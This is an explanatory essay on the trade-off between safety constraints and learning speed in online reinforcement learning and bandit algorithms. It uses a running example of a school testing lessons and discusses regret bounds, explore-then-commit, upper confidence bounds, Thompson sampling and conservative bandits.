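# Safety versus learning speed in online reinforcement learning, and who bears the cost of early mistakes

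## An algorithm that learns from the people it serves

Online reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better decisions by making them, for real people or on real equipment, and observing the results. Tutoring software, recommender systems, health apps and some clinical trials use it. The program starts out knowing little, so the people it serves first usually get worse decisions than those it serves later. Limits on what the program may try can protect these first people, but they can also slow learning.

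In an online course with a dozen activities, a new student takes a pre-test. The program then assigns activities one at a time, recording each score, until it assigns the final test. It uses the student's gain from pre-test to final test to shift its later choices a little towards whatever seemed to help. The program is close to guessing when it chooses activities for the first student, but by the thousandth its choices are based on 999 earlier results. Students can't tell from the screen whether they got an early or a late version.

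*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that deal with people, gives the standard vocabulary. The program is the learning system, and each thing it can assign is an action. The reward is the number the system is built to maximize. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) counted the test questions a student newly got right and subtracted a fifth of a point for each activity along the way. The designer defines the reward, and anything left out, such as boredom, does not count toward it. The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and learning means changing that rule. An episode is one student's passage through the course.

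Suppose the first few students did well with a video, and nobody has tried the written explanation. Giving the next student the video is exploitation, or picking the action that looks best so far, while giving the written explanation is exploration, or picking another action to learn how well it works. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody can observe regret in a real deployment, because calculating it requires knowing the best policy, which is still unknown.

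A learning system can also train in a simulator or on stored records of past decisions and their results. The program that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo learned entirely in simulation, so its practice crashes hurt nobody, and its makers then froze the policy. Companies often begin with stored records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a routine in which engineers train a policy on logs and then test it on a small share of live traffic before a wider launch. According to the same survey, Meta trains its bidding policy on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are costly.

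But records only hold the results of actions that somebody took, so they can't show how well a lesson would have worked if no teacher ever gave it. New users may also differ from the people in the records. Simulated people are a weak substitute for real ones. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on real use partly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and it produces a new version about every five hours. For its Tab model, which suggests code, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Everyone who uses one of these versions helps train the next. A poor lesson or drug does much more harm than a poor code suggestion, which wastes a moment of a programmer's time.

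### Two lessons and 1,000 students

In the simplest form of the problem, the system makes one choice for each person rather than choosing a sequence of activities. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because it resembles a gambler deciding which of several machines to play next without knowing their average payouts. The system receives only the reward of the option it chose. If a student fails after one lesson, nobody finds out how that student would have done with the other.

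Suppose 1,000 students arrive one after another, and each gets one of two lessons and then a test. Lesson A is the baseline, the lesson already in use, and years of results put its pass rate at 60%. Lesson B is new, and nobody knows whether its pass rate is 70% or 40%.

Suppose the learning system gives lesson B to every second student among the first hundred and then, for simplicity, correctly picks the better lesson for the other nine hundred. If B is the 70% lesson, then compared with using lesson A alone, expected passes rise from 60 to 65 among the first hundred students and from 540 to 630 among the rest. If B is the 40% lesson, expected passes among the first hundred fall from 60 to 50, and the rest get A and lose nothing. The early students therefore risk losing ten passes for a possible gain of five, while the later students could gain ninety without risking a loss.

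The regret is 5 passes if B is good and 10 if B is bad. A learning system that never tries B has a regret of 100 passes if B is good and 0 if B is bad.

A bandit that uses information about the student is called a contextual bandit. Given pre-test scores, it may learn that B suits beginners and A suits everyone else. Full reinforcement learning adds actions that change later situations. A hard exercise may lower today's score but raise the final mark, or it may make the student quit, after which no action can help. There is also far more to learn, because a course that uses each of twelve activities once has 479,001,600 possible orders, and a thousand students can try only a tiny fraction of them.

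The difference also affects who suffers from early mistakes. An adaptive trial, in which the treatment probabilities change as results arrive, generally makes one decision per patient, so a patient who is assigned the worse drug early on does not benefit from what the doctors learn. A health app that decides several times a day whether to suggest a walk makes many decisions about the same person, who may get poor suggestions in the first weeks and better ones later.

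### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" for rules that permit very different things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing a safety requirement and mentions several more. Most arguments over early users concern three broader requirements: total results stay near the baseline, no single step crosses a limit, and no irreversible harm occurs.

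For the idea about totals, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, invent a web company whose manager wants to try new page designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. In symbols, the company needs

$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t}{t} \ge (1-\alpha)\, b \qquad \text{after every round } t,$$

where $m_1$ is the expected reward of the option that the learning system chose in the first round, $m_2$ that of its choice in the second, and so on; $b$ is the baseline's expected reward per round, and $\alpha$ is the share the company can bear to lose, here 0.1. A requirement of this kind is a safety floor. For the two lessons it means an average of at least 54 expected passes per hundred students, at every point in the sequence.

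Suppose B is the 40% lesson. If seven students get A and then three get B, the expected number of passes is 4.2 + 1.2 = 5.4, exactly 90% of the 6.0 expected if all ten got A. This meets the floor, but three students have had a lesson with two-thirds of the usual success rate. Teaching those three first would break the rule, because the total must be at or above the floor after every student.

A limit on every single step is stricter. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires each action to have an expected reward of at least a set share of the baseline's. If the share is 90%, a lesson with a 40% pass rate cannot be given to even one student. The learning system does not know B's pass rate in advance, so it cannot just give B to a student to find out. It can instead give a student a one-in-ten chance of B, and otherwise A, which keeps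 the student's expected pass rate at 54% or higher even if B's pass rate is zero. A student who draws B still bears the full risk that B is worse.

Moradipari and colleagues suggest that a trial under their rule does no harm to "any single patient's health". That seems too strong, because the rule bounds an expectation, and a treatment that helps on average can still have bad side effects in a particular patient. Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026) make this point about a related assumption of their own in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*.

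Engineers often need a hard constraint, a limit that must hold at every step rather than on average or in total, such as a rule that a robot arm never enters the space where a worker stands. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that in such cases any allowance above zero permits some violations, and that the size of that allowance reflects an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. For example, a limit of 0.01 crashes per flight on average allows one crash in every hundred flights.

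A different concern is irreversible harm. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain that most exploration methods assume a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Such a world is called ergodic, meaning that some course of action leads from any situation to any other. A robot helicopter's world is not ergodic, because the helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. They require that, whenever the operator recalls the helicopter, it can still get home with at least a chosen probability. In the online course, the closest equivalent to a crash is a student quitting for good.

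A list of forbidden situations does not guarantee this. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a case in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same situation, and the danger depends on what else the policy does and how often. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) likewise distinguishes being within the limits now from staying within them. For example, a car travelling at a legal speed on ice is within the limits now but may slide off the road at a sharp bend ahead.

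The three ideas of safety only partly overlap. Keeping every step above 90% of the baseline also keeps the total above 90%. But a trial can satisfy both rules and still kill someone, because one death barely changes a large average. Conversely, a course can avoid every irreversible harm and still give its first two hundred students bad lessons.

### Who may pay

Early users, whom a learning system serves while it still knows little, seem most likely to be harmed by its mistakes. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) note in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treat exploration as an externality, a burden that one party's presence imposes on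 another. The system would pass over the action that looks best for the current user only to benefit future users. Gazi and colleagues warn that even algorithms with good guarantees about total regret may do very poorly at the start.

When the learning system explores too little, later users wait longer for a good policy or never get one. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) argues that a moral duty to give every patient in a study only the treatment that looks best may slow learning and so produce other kinds of unfairness. This loss is easy to overlook because a student who fails after lesson A has no way of knowing that lesson B would have worked, and has nobody to complain to.

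The owner of the system bears the lost revenue, broken equipment and engineering time. Raghavan and colleagues point out that, even apart from fairness, deliberate exploration is risky in the short term, complicates the design and tends to need management's agreement. Unlike student 1, though, the owner chose the arrangement and keeps the improved policy. The owner also usually helps define the reward, and Whittlestone and colleagues expect reward functions to favour the people who design them or profit from them, even when everyone means well.

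A system's mistakes can harm bystanders who don't use it. Whittlestone and colleagues mention pedestrians in the path of a self-driving car and a hospital that loses electricity because of an energy controller's error. The textbook section *Social Impact* describes a coffee delivery robot that might try hitting people while exploring, even though the best way to deliver the coffee may be perfectly safe. Those people weren't going to get the coffee, so the promise of a better policy later is worth little to them.

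A safety floor on total reward suits the owner best, because the owner's income is also a total. An early user has more reason to want a limit on each step, and a pedestrian needs a limit that is never broken.

Total regret, the usual measure of success, hides these differences. Standard methods minimise it and so treat early exploration, in the words of Sarkar and colleagues, as "an acceptable amortized cost". They note that an algorithm can have close to the best possible average regret even after giving a sizeable share of its first users an expected reward of zero. In the two-lesson course with a bad lesson B, the loss averages one pass per hundred students over the whole thousand. But the whole loss falls on the fifty students who got B, whose pass rate was 20 percentage points lower than it would have been with lesson A. Never trying B would protect those fifty, but it would forgo a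 hundred passes if B turned out to be good. This leaves open how far to protect them and who should have a say in that decision.

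## Why the first episodes are worse than later ones

A learning system can measure how well a lesson works only by giving it to students. If one lesson is worse than another, some students have to get the worse one before anyone knows it is worse, and most of them come early in the sequence.

Suppose the school now has two new lessons and no record of either. One passes 50% of students and the other 70%, but the learning system knows neither rate. As before, 1,000 students arrive one after another. Each student who gets the weaker lesson costs 0.2 expected passes, so the regret is 0.2 times the number of students who get it. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, wrote regret this way for any number of options:

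$$R(T) = \sum_a \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]$$

Here $T$ is the number of users served, $\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]$ is the average number of them who get option $a$, and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the expected reward of the best option and that of option $a$. The total is the same whether the first users or the last ones get the inferior options. The loss comes early because of how much evidence the system needs and when it needs it.

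### Why testing can never stop entirely

A system that always gave the stronger lesson would have no regret at this school. It would do terribly at a school where the other lesson was better, and it would never try that lesson. Lai and Robbins therefore considered only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, whatever the true rates are. They proved that every such rule must try each inferior option a number of times that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of $T$.

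Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, give a short proof of a version without the exact constant. Applied to the two lessons, their argument compares the school with a second one that is identical except that the weaker lesson passes 85% of students there. A good system should rarely give this lesson at the first school and nearly always give it at the second. The other lesson works equally well at both schools, so only students who take the weaker lesson provide evidence of which school the system is in.

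Let $X$ be the average number of students who take the doubtful lesson at the first school, and let $I$ be the average evidence from one of them. Statisticians measure this evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two pass rates are equal and grows as they move apart. For 50% and 85% it is about 0.34. The total evidence is $IX$, and a standard inequality converts it into a minimum loss:

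$$\max(R_1, R_2) \ge \frac{\delta T}{4}\, e^{-IX}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the regrets at the two schools and $\delta$ is the smaller of the two costs of a wrong choice, here 0.15.

If $X$ stays at 5 however many students arrive, then $e^{-IX}$ is about 0.19, and one school or the other keeps losing at least 0.7 passes per hundred students. The total loss therefore grows in proportion to $T$ unless $X$ rises. Because $X$ is in the exponent, it only has to rise as fast as $\log T$.

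Lai and Robbins also found the exact long-run rate, which is at least $\ln T / I$ tries of each inferior option. In this formula $I$ compares the inferior option with the best one, since the hardest possibility to rule out is that the weaker lesson is really very slightly better than the stronger one. To calculate $I$, divide the weaker lesson's pass rate by the stronger one's, do the same with the failure rates, and take the logarithm of each ratio. Then average the two logarithms, weighted by how often students on the weaker lesson pass and fail:

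$$I = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087$$

Dividing $\ln T$ by this number gives about 79 students who get the weaker lesson among the first 1,000, and about 158 among the first million. So as many students get the weaker lesson in the first 1,000 as in the next 999,000.

The logarithm understates how much of the loss comes at the start. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) show in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that regret goes through three phases. At first the system uses all options about equally, and the loss grows almost linearly. Then differences between the options begin to show. The logarithmic phase comes last, when new trials merely confirm what the system has already learned. Garivier and his colleagues warn that many applications never reach this phase, especially those with many options.

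They also prove a minimum length for the first phase. If the two lessons had pass rates of 50% and 51%, any rule that does at least as well as random choice would, on average, give the weaker lesson to at least a quarter of the first 600 or so students. With pass rates of 50% and 70%, the guarantee covers only the first student, so it is very conservative.

### Fifty students for each lesson

The simplest way to test the lessons is to give each to 50 students and then give the apparent winner to the other 900. Theorists call this explore-then-commit. The observed pass rates will differ by 0.2 on average, but chance moves that difference around with a standard deviation of

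$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.096.$$

The weaker lesson comes out ahead only if chance outweighs the difference of about 2.09 standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, this happens about 1.9% of the time.

During the trial, 50 of the first 100 students get the weaker lesson, which reduces the expected number of passes by 10. There is then a 1.9% chance that all 900 remaining students get the weaker lesson and lose 180 passes, which adds 3.3 to the expected loss, for a total of about 13.3. An early student's expected loss is about 27 times a later student's.

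A shorter trial looks kinder to early students, and a longer one looks safer for later ones:

| Students given each lesson | Chance of picking the weaker lesson | Expected passes lost during the trial | Expected passes lost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4% | 4.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 10.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 80 | 0.4% | 16.0 | 0.7 | 16.7 |

With 20 students per lesson, the first hundred students lose about 5 expected passes instead of 10, counting the 60 who arrive after the trial. The other 900 lose about 17 instead of 3. That 17 is an average. In most schools they lose nothing, but in about one in eleven, every student after the trial gets the weaker lesson, and nobody notices because the testing is over. With 80 per lesson that risk almost disappears, but students 101 to 160 are still used to test a question that the first hundred had mostly answered.

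An average of 13.3 lost passes means about 67 students get the weaker lesson, fewer than the 79 from Lai and Robbins's formula. The number can be lower because their bound holds only as $T$ becomes very large, and only for rules that do well for every pair of pass rates. A trial of 50 students per lesson happens to suit this gap and this number of students. If the pass rates were 50% and 55%, the same trial would pick the weaker lesson about 31% of the time.

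The school could protect early students by spreading the trials out over the year, but the other students would do worse. *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows, in a related problem, that a fixed number of exploratory actions produces the least expected regret when they all come at the beginning. The same reasoning applies to the lessons, because the earlier a result arrives, the more choices it can improve. So the early loss is partly a consequence of learning efficiently. It is also why a company might want a safety floor, since standard bandit algorithms, as Wu and colleagues put it, experiment "wildly" at first.

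### Three ways to spread the trials

Explore-then-commit runs all its trials at the start and then stops exploring. The trial length can be fixed in advance, or the system can alternate between the lessons until the difference is convincing. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, analysed both versions for two options whose rewards follow a bell curve with variance one. If the gap $\Delta$ between the options is unknown, no fixed trial length keeps regret logarithmic. With a flexible length, the lowest possible regret in the long run is about $4\ln T/\Delta$, twice the $2\ln T/\Delta$ that the best rules without a commitment achieve. Committing increases regret because the system can't switch back if the option that looked better at first later disappoints.

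The second way is to use upper confidence bounds, an idea that Lai and Robbins introduced. For each lesson the system takes the observed pass rate and adds a margin for uncertainty, then gives the next student the lesson with the highest sum. One common version of the score is

$$\text{observed pass rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

where $t$ is the number of students so far and $N$ is the number who got this lesson. A lesson can score well because it works or because few students have tried it. Each trial shrinks its margin, while the margin of a neglected lesson slowly grows with $\ln t$ until the system tries it again.

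In an idealised run, where each observed pass rate always equals the true one, this rule gives the weaker lesson to about 23 of the first 100 students and about 61 of the next 900. The fixed trial of 50 students per lesson gives it to 50 of the first 100 and, on average, 17 of the next 900. The first 100 students do much better under upper confidence bounds, and the later ones do somewhat worse. The total loss is about 17 passes, compared with 13 for the fixed trial, partly because this version of the rule uses a generous margin and partly because the length of the fixed trial suited the gap between the two pass rates.

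The third way, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible pass rates for each lesson, draws one value at random from each range, and gives the student the lesson with the higher value. A lesson's chance of being chosen equals the current probability that it is the best. The first student is equally likely to get either lesson. After ten students have taken each lesson, with five passing one and seven passing the other, the next student has roughly a one-in-five chance of getting the apparently weaker lesson. After 50 students each, with 25 and 35 passes, that chance is about 2%.

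Thompson sampling also matches the best long-run rate. *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that its regret approaches $2\ln T/\Delta$ for each inferior option, even when the system updates only after each batch of results. *MINTS* (2026) proves a matching limit on the number of trials for a simplified version of the method.

It is less clear how much the factor of two matters in practice. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) removes it by exploring in two separate stages, which would suit an organisation that can't change its policy often. But *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) reports that this method has very large regret in experiments and performs much worse than ordinary upper confidence bounds. When Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore simulated their rules, the flexible version of explore-then-commit did very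 well on short runs. With a gap of 0.2, it fell behind only after far more than 250 rounds. A small school might reasonably prefer this version, since a trial with a definite end is also easier to explain to parents.

A cruder rule, epsilon-greedy, chooses at random for a fixed share of students and picks the lesson that looks best so far for the rest. If the share is 10%, about 5% of students still get the weaker lesson after the system has identified it. This reduces the expected number of passes by one per hundred late students for as long as the course runs.

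Even good learning rules occasionally make bad choices late on. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that a bound on total regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, and that an algorithm with the best possible regret may still give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients. They prove that no algorithm can both keep expected regret growing more slowly than $T$ and guarantee a finite limit on the number of substantial mistakes for every two-option problem. They propose a standard that, with high probability, limits the number of mistakes of every size at once, but it leaves a small chance that the system settles on the wrong option and never corrects itself. So although later users are better off on average, a particular student may still do worse than an earlier one.

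### When one decision leads to another

So far each student has had one lesson, and a random choice between two lessons loses only half the gap. In full reinforcement learning, where the system chooses a whole sequence of actions, the first episodes can be much worse, because a system without earlier data starts with a roughly random policy. A random sequence of activities may make no sense as a course even if each activity is good.

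In the extreme case, an agent gets no reward until it completes a whole sequence of actions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the example of a boat that starts in the top left corner of a square grid with $N$ rows. At each step the boat moves down and either left or right, and a chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure or a bomb. The boat reaches the chest only if it goes right every time, and each move right carries a small penalty. A boat that turns left halfway through an early episode has therefore been penalized without learning anything about the chest.

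A boat that moves at random reaches the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode. For $N = 50$ it would need about 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average. (The paper gives "over a quintillion", which looks like a slip.) A system that heads for the parts of the grid it hasn't visited needs at most 50 episodes. The paper calls this deep exploration, which means taking an action because it leads somewhere informative later. If a course had two choices at each of twelve steps and only one sequence worked, random choice would find that sequence for about one student in 4,096.

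Small immediate rewards can make matters worse. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a standard test called RiverSwim, in which a swimmer can collect a reward of 5 at each step by staying at one end of a river. The reward at the other end is 10,000 a step, but getting there takes many strokes against the current with no reward along the way. A system that keeps taking the small reward collects 1,000 per episode, and its results give no sign that it is missing a larger one. A tutoring program could likewise stick with easy exercises that raise today's score.

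Delayed rewards are a problem even when every sequence of actions earns some reward. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a health app whose real aim is a person's cardiovascular health after six months. Everyone who joins before the first six-month results come in gets a policy that isn't based on any such results. When the results arrive, the system still has to work out which of its many suggestions affected the outcome.

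Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, established how many episodes a system needs in the worst case. Take a problem with $S$ possible situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, where each step earns between 0 and 1. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward, the system needs about

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

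episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this for every problem of that size.

For a simple course with ten levels of student knowledge, twelve activities and twelve steps, getting within 10% of the maximum reward would take on the order of 144,000 students. The same formula gives about 200 students for a single choice between two lessons. These figures show only the scale, but the difference is large enough to matter, and most of it comes from the course's length and the number of knowledge levels.

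They also show that, in the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been about $SAH$ of them, which is 1,440 for this course. All 1,000 students could therefore take the course before any algorithm could guarantee a real improvement. Earlier methods had an even longer "burn-in", the number of episodes before their guarantees became as good as possible. For one well-known method it is about $S^3AH^3$, or some 20 million students here. Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in, so their algorithm's guarantee matches the best possible one from the start, but even the best possible guarantee is very poor for the first students.

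Real courses are usually easier than the worst case, because knowledge of one activity often carries over to similar ones and many sequences may work nearly as well as the best. Gazi and colleagues consider worst-case bounds too pessimistic for many applications. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for any particular course, though it is still a good reason to keep the numbers of situations and steps small.

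### When the first users lose little

Early episodes need not be bad if the system starts with a good policy. A warm start from past data can leave it with little to learn if the new users resemble the old ones. Another school's experience can have the same effect. Jung and colleagues show that if another decision maker has tried every option often enough, someone who can watch its choices and results can keep total regret below a fixed amount, however many rounds follow. The second school's students then do well because the first school tested the options, including the poor ones, on its own students.

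It also helps to know the best option's expected reward, even without knowing which option it is. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz mention earlier results showing that regret can stay bounded in this case. For example, a school that knew its best lesson had a 70% pass rate could stop testing once it found a lesson with that rate.

Differences between users can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Jung and colleagues cite several findings of this kind, including one by Raghavan and colleagues. For example, if one of two lessons looks better for beginners and the other for advanced students, a system that gives each student the lesson that looks better for them will collect data on both. This fails if the same lesson looks better for everyone.

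The first users also lose little when the options are nearly equal. If 50% of students passed with one lesson and 51% with the other, giving each lesson to half the school all year would lose only 5 expected passes. But the options have to be very close. At 50% and 60%, even a well-chosen trial of about 100 students per lesson loses around 16 passes, more than the 13 lost at 50% and 70%. Although large gaps do more harm per student, they show up quickly, and tiny gaps hardly matter. The total loss is therefore greatest for gaps in between, which matter but take a long time to detect.

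Regret measures early users' results against the best possible treatment, which nobody could have reliably given them at the time. They may still do better than under the old arrangement. If the school's previous lesson passed 40% of students, the first hundred students in the trial can expect 60 passes instead of 40, although the stronger lesson alone would be expected to produce 70. If the previous lesson passed 65%, they can expect 5 fewer passes than if the school had changed nothing.

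## What a guaranteed minimum costs in learning speed

A school that already has a lesson with known results can limit its early losses by using that lesson often enough to keep its total results close to normal. This leaves fewer students to test new lessons on, so the school learns more slowly. Wu and colleagues, who gave the example of a web company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue, calculated how much this kind of guaranteed minimum slows learning.

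Suppose the school knows that 50% of students pass with its old lesson, and it has no data on its one new lesson. It accepts a loss of at most 10%, so $\alpha = 0.1$. After every student, the floor then requires an average of at least 45 expected passes per hundred students so far.

### A budget for experiments

Wu and colleagues keep track of the floor with a budget, which is the amount by which the total so far exceeds the required minimum:

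$$Z_t = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t - (1-\alpha)\,b\,t$$

As before, $m_1$, $m_2$ and so on are the expected rewards of the choices made so far, and $b$ is the baseline's expected reward. The floor holds as long as the budget is never negative. Each student who gets the old lesson adds $\alpha b$, or 0.05 passes, to the budget. A student who gets a lesson that nobody passes takes 0.45 out of it. Nine students on the old lesson therefore add enough to the budget to cover one trial of the new one, even if the new one is useless.

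The obvious plan is to save first and explore later, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. The system uses only the baseline until its savings would cover the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose over the planned period. Then it runs that algorithm with no further checks. If the worst loss is $R$ passes, saving takes $R/(\alpha b)$ students, or 20 students for every pass that could be lost.

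With $K$ new options and $T$ students, the worst loss of a good algorithm is roughly $\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For one new lesson and 1,000 students, this is about 32 passes, so the school would use the old lesson for the first 632 students. If 70% of students would pass with the new lesson, about 126 fewer of those 632 pass than if they had been given it. With 100,000 students, the worst loss, the number of students given the old lesson at the start, and the number of passes forgone are all ten times larger.

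The floor thus multiplies the regret, which for BudgetFirst can be as large as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha b}\sqrt{KT\log\left(\frac{\log T}{\delta}\right)}$$

up to a constant, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Most of the saving is unnecessary. The algorithm rarely suffers its worst loss, and it learns as it goes, so the school doesn't need to cover every possible future mistake before the first trial.

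### Conservative UCB

The better rule, Conservative UCB, saves only enough for the next trial. It adds a check to the upper-confidence-bound method. For each new student, the system does the following:

1. It takes the baseline's expected reward as known, so the baseline's upper and lower estimates are both $b$.
2. For each new option, it calculates the usual upper estimate. It also subtracts the margin from the observed average to get a lower estimate, which it raises to zero if the result is negative. An untried option has a lower estimate of zero and no upper limit.
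3. It finds the option with the highest upper estimate, as the ordinary rule would.
4. It calculates what the budget would be after using that option. In this sum, each past use of the baseline counts as $b$, and each use of a new option, including the proposed one, counts only as that option's current lower estimate.
5. If the result is zero or more, it uses the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

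The simplest margin in the paper is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\psi(N)}{N}}, \qquad \psi(N) = 2\ln\frac{K N^3}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of students who have tried the option.

For student 1, the new lesson has the highest upper estimate, but trying it could leave the budget at −0.45, so the student gets the old lesson. Student 10 is the first to get the new lesson. By then, the nine students on the old lesson have contributed 4.5 expected passes, exactly the minimum for ten students, so the minimum is met even if the new lesson contributes none.

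Even if student 10 passes, the lower estimate stays at zero, because with $\delta$ at 5% the margin after one trial is about 2.4 and pass rates only range from 0 to 1. The next trial comes with student 20, and after that one student in ten gets the new lesson. After 50 trials, which take 500 students, the margin is still 0.77, so even 35 passes would leave the lower estimate at zero.

A stricter floor slows this down further. If the school accepts a loss of only 2%, each student on the old lesson adds 0.01 to the budget and a useless trial takes out 0.49. The school can't run its first trial until student 50, and it can run only 20 trials in a thousand students.

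The effect of the 10% floor depends on how good the new lesson is. If 70% of students pass with the new lesson, an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule with the same margins would have given it to all of the first 500 students. With the floor, 450 of them get the old lesson, and 90 fewer pass as a result. If only 10% pass with the new lesson, the 50 students who get it have 20 fewer passes than they would have had with the old one. The floor spreads these 50 trials over 500 students instead of giving them all to the first 50.

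The floor can also reduce the total loss when a system is slow to drop a bad option. With these wide margins, the ordinary rule would give a 10% lesson to about the first 244 students before dropping it, losing 98 passes. (This assumes, as in the last section's idealised run, that the observed pass rate always equals the true one.) With the floor, only 100 of the first 1,000 students get the lesson, losing 40 passes. In a much larger school, the trials would continue and the loss would eventually reach that of the ordinary rule.

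### Why the cost stops growing

If 70% of students pass with the new lesson, the lower estimate of its pass rate eventually rises above zero, and each trial uses less of the budget. The rule also revalues all the earlier trials at the new estimate, which frees more of the budget. In the idealised run, about 740 students get the old lesson before the floor stops mattering, around student 950. About 150 fewer of them pass than would have with the new lesson, whether the school has 1,000 students or 100,000.

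Wu and colleagues prove a general version. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB keeps the floor at every moment and has a regret of at most

$$\sum_{\Delta_i>0}\left(\Delta_i+\frac{4L}{\Delta_i}\right) + \frac{2\Delta_0}{\alpha b}\left(K+1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{3L}{\max(\Delta_i,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_i)}\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best option and new option $i$, $\Delta_0$ is the same gap for the baseline, and $L = \psi(T)$, which grows with the logarithm of $T$. The first sum is the ordinary cost of learning, and everything after it is the cost of the floor. In the worst case the total is of order

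$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha b}.$$

The factor $1/(\alpha b)$ no longer multiplies $\sqrt{T}$, so the penalty is additive. This works because the rule requires only limited savings. After enough trials, a poor option stops looking promising and a good one starts to add to the budget. If the school doesn't know the old lesson's pass rate, the system can estimate it as it runs, and the bound stays of the same order.

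The bound is useless as a forecast for one school, because it allows a regret of about 5,700 passes in the two-lesson example, where a thousand students could lose at most 200. It does show when a strict floor adds little regret. If the old lesson is nearly as good as the best one, $\Delta_0$ is small and students lose few passes while the system uses it. If the other options are clearly bad, the system drops them quickly. A strict floor adds a lot of regret when the old lesson is poor, which is also when the school has the most to gain from learning.

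No cleverer rule can avoid the additive penalty altogether. Wu and colleagues show that for any rule that keeps the floor there is some set of pass rates at which its expected regret is at least

$$\max\left(\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,\alpha b},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\sqrt{16e+8}}\right)$$

provided that $b$ is not too close to 0 or 1. The number $16e+8$ is about 51.5.

To see where the first term comes from, imagine a school where every new lesson is worse than the old one by a small amount $\Delta$. At other schools, one of the new lessons is better by $\Delta$ instead. The system needs at least $1/(4\Delta^2)$ trials of each lesson to tell these schools apart, and at the first school those trials lead to a total loss of $K/(4\Delta)$. The floor allows a loss of only $\alpha b T$, so the system can't test for differences smaller than $K/(4\alpha b T)$ without breaking it. At some school, the system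 will therefore miss an improvement of about that size. Over $T$ students, the resulting loss is around $K/(4\alpha b)$, which does not depend on $T$. The theorem's constant is smaller because the full proof has to allow for chance.

For one new lesson and 1,000 students, the floor's term is larger than the other only if the permitted loss is below about 0.9%. This figure is rough because the theorem assumes noisier results than pass or fail, but it suggests that a 90% floor should, in principle, slow learning only slightly. The 150 passes in the example come mostly from the rule's wide margins.

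The proof uses only the requirement that the floor holds at the end, so checking it after every student doesn't raise the theoretical minimum regret. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, however, an earlier algorithm that has to meet the floor only at the end had much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early. It also fell below the floor in the early rounds, which the manager in their web company example was trying to prevent.

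All this assumes fixed pass rates. If results can follow any pattern, the penalty that Wu and colleagues prove for a similar rule grows with $1/(\alpha b)^2$. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this growth.

### Cheaper floors

Later work has mostly tried to make the system less cautious without weakening the guarantee. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to choices that depend on the person, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so there is a fixed limit to how much the guarantee slows learning. In the paper's simulations, the same algorithm without the guarantee fell below the required minimum in a large share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the permitted loss was small.

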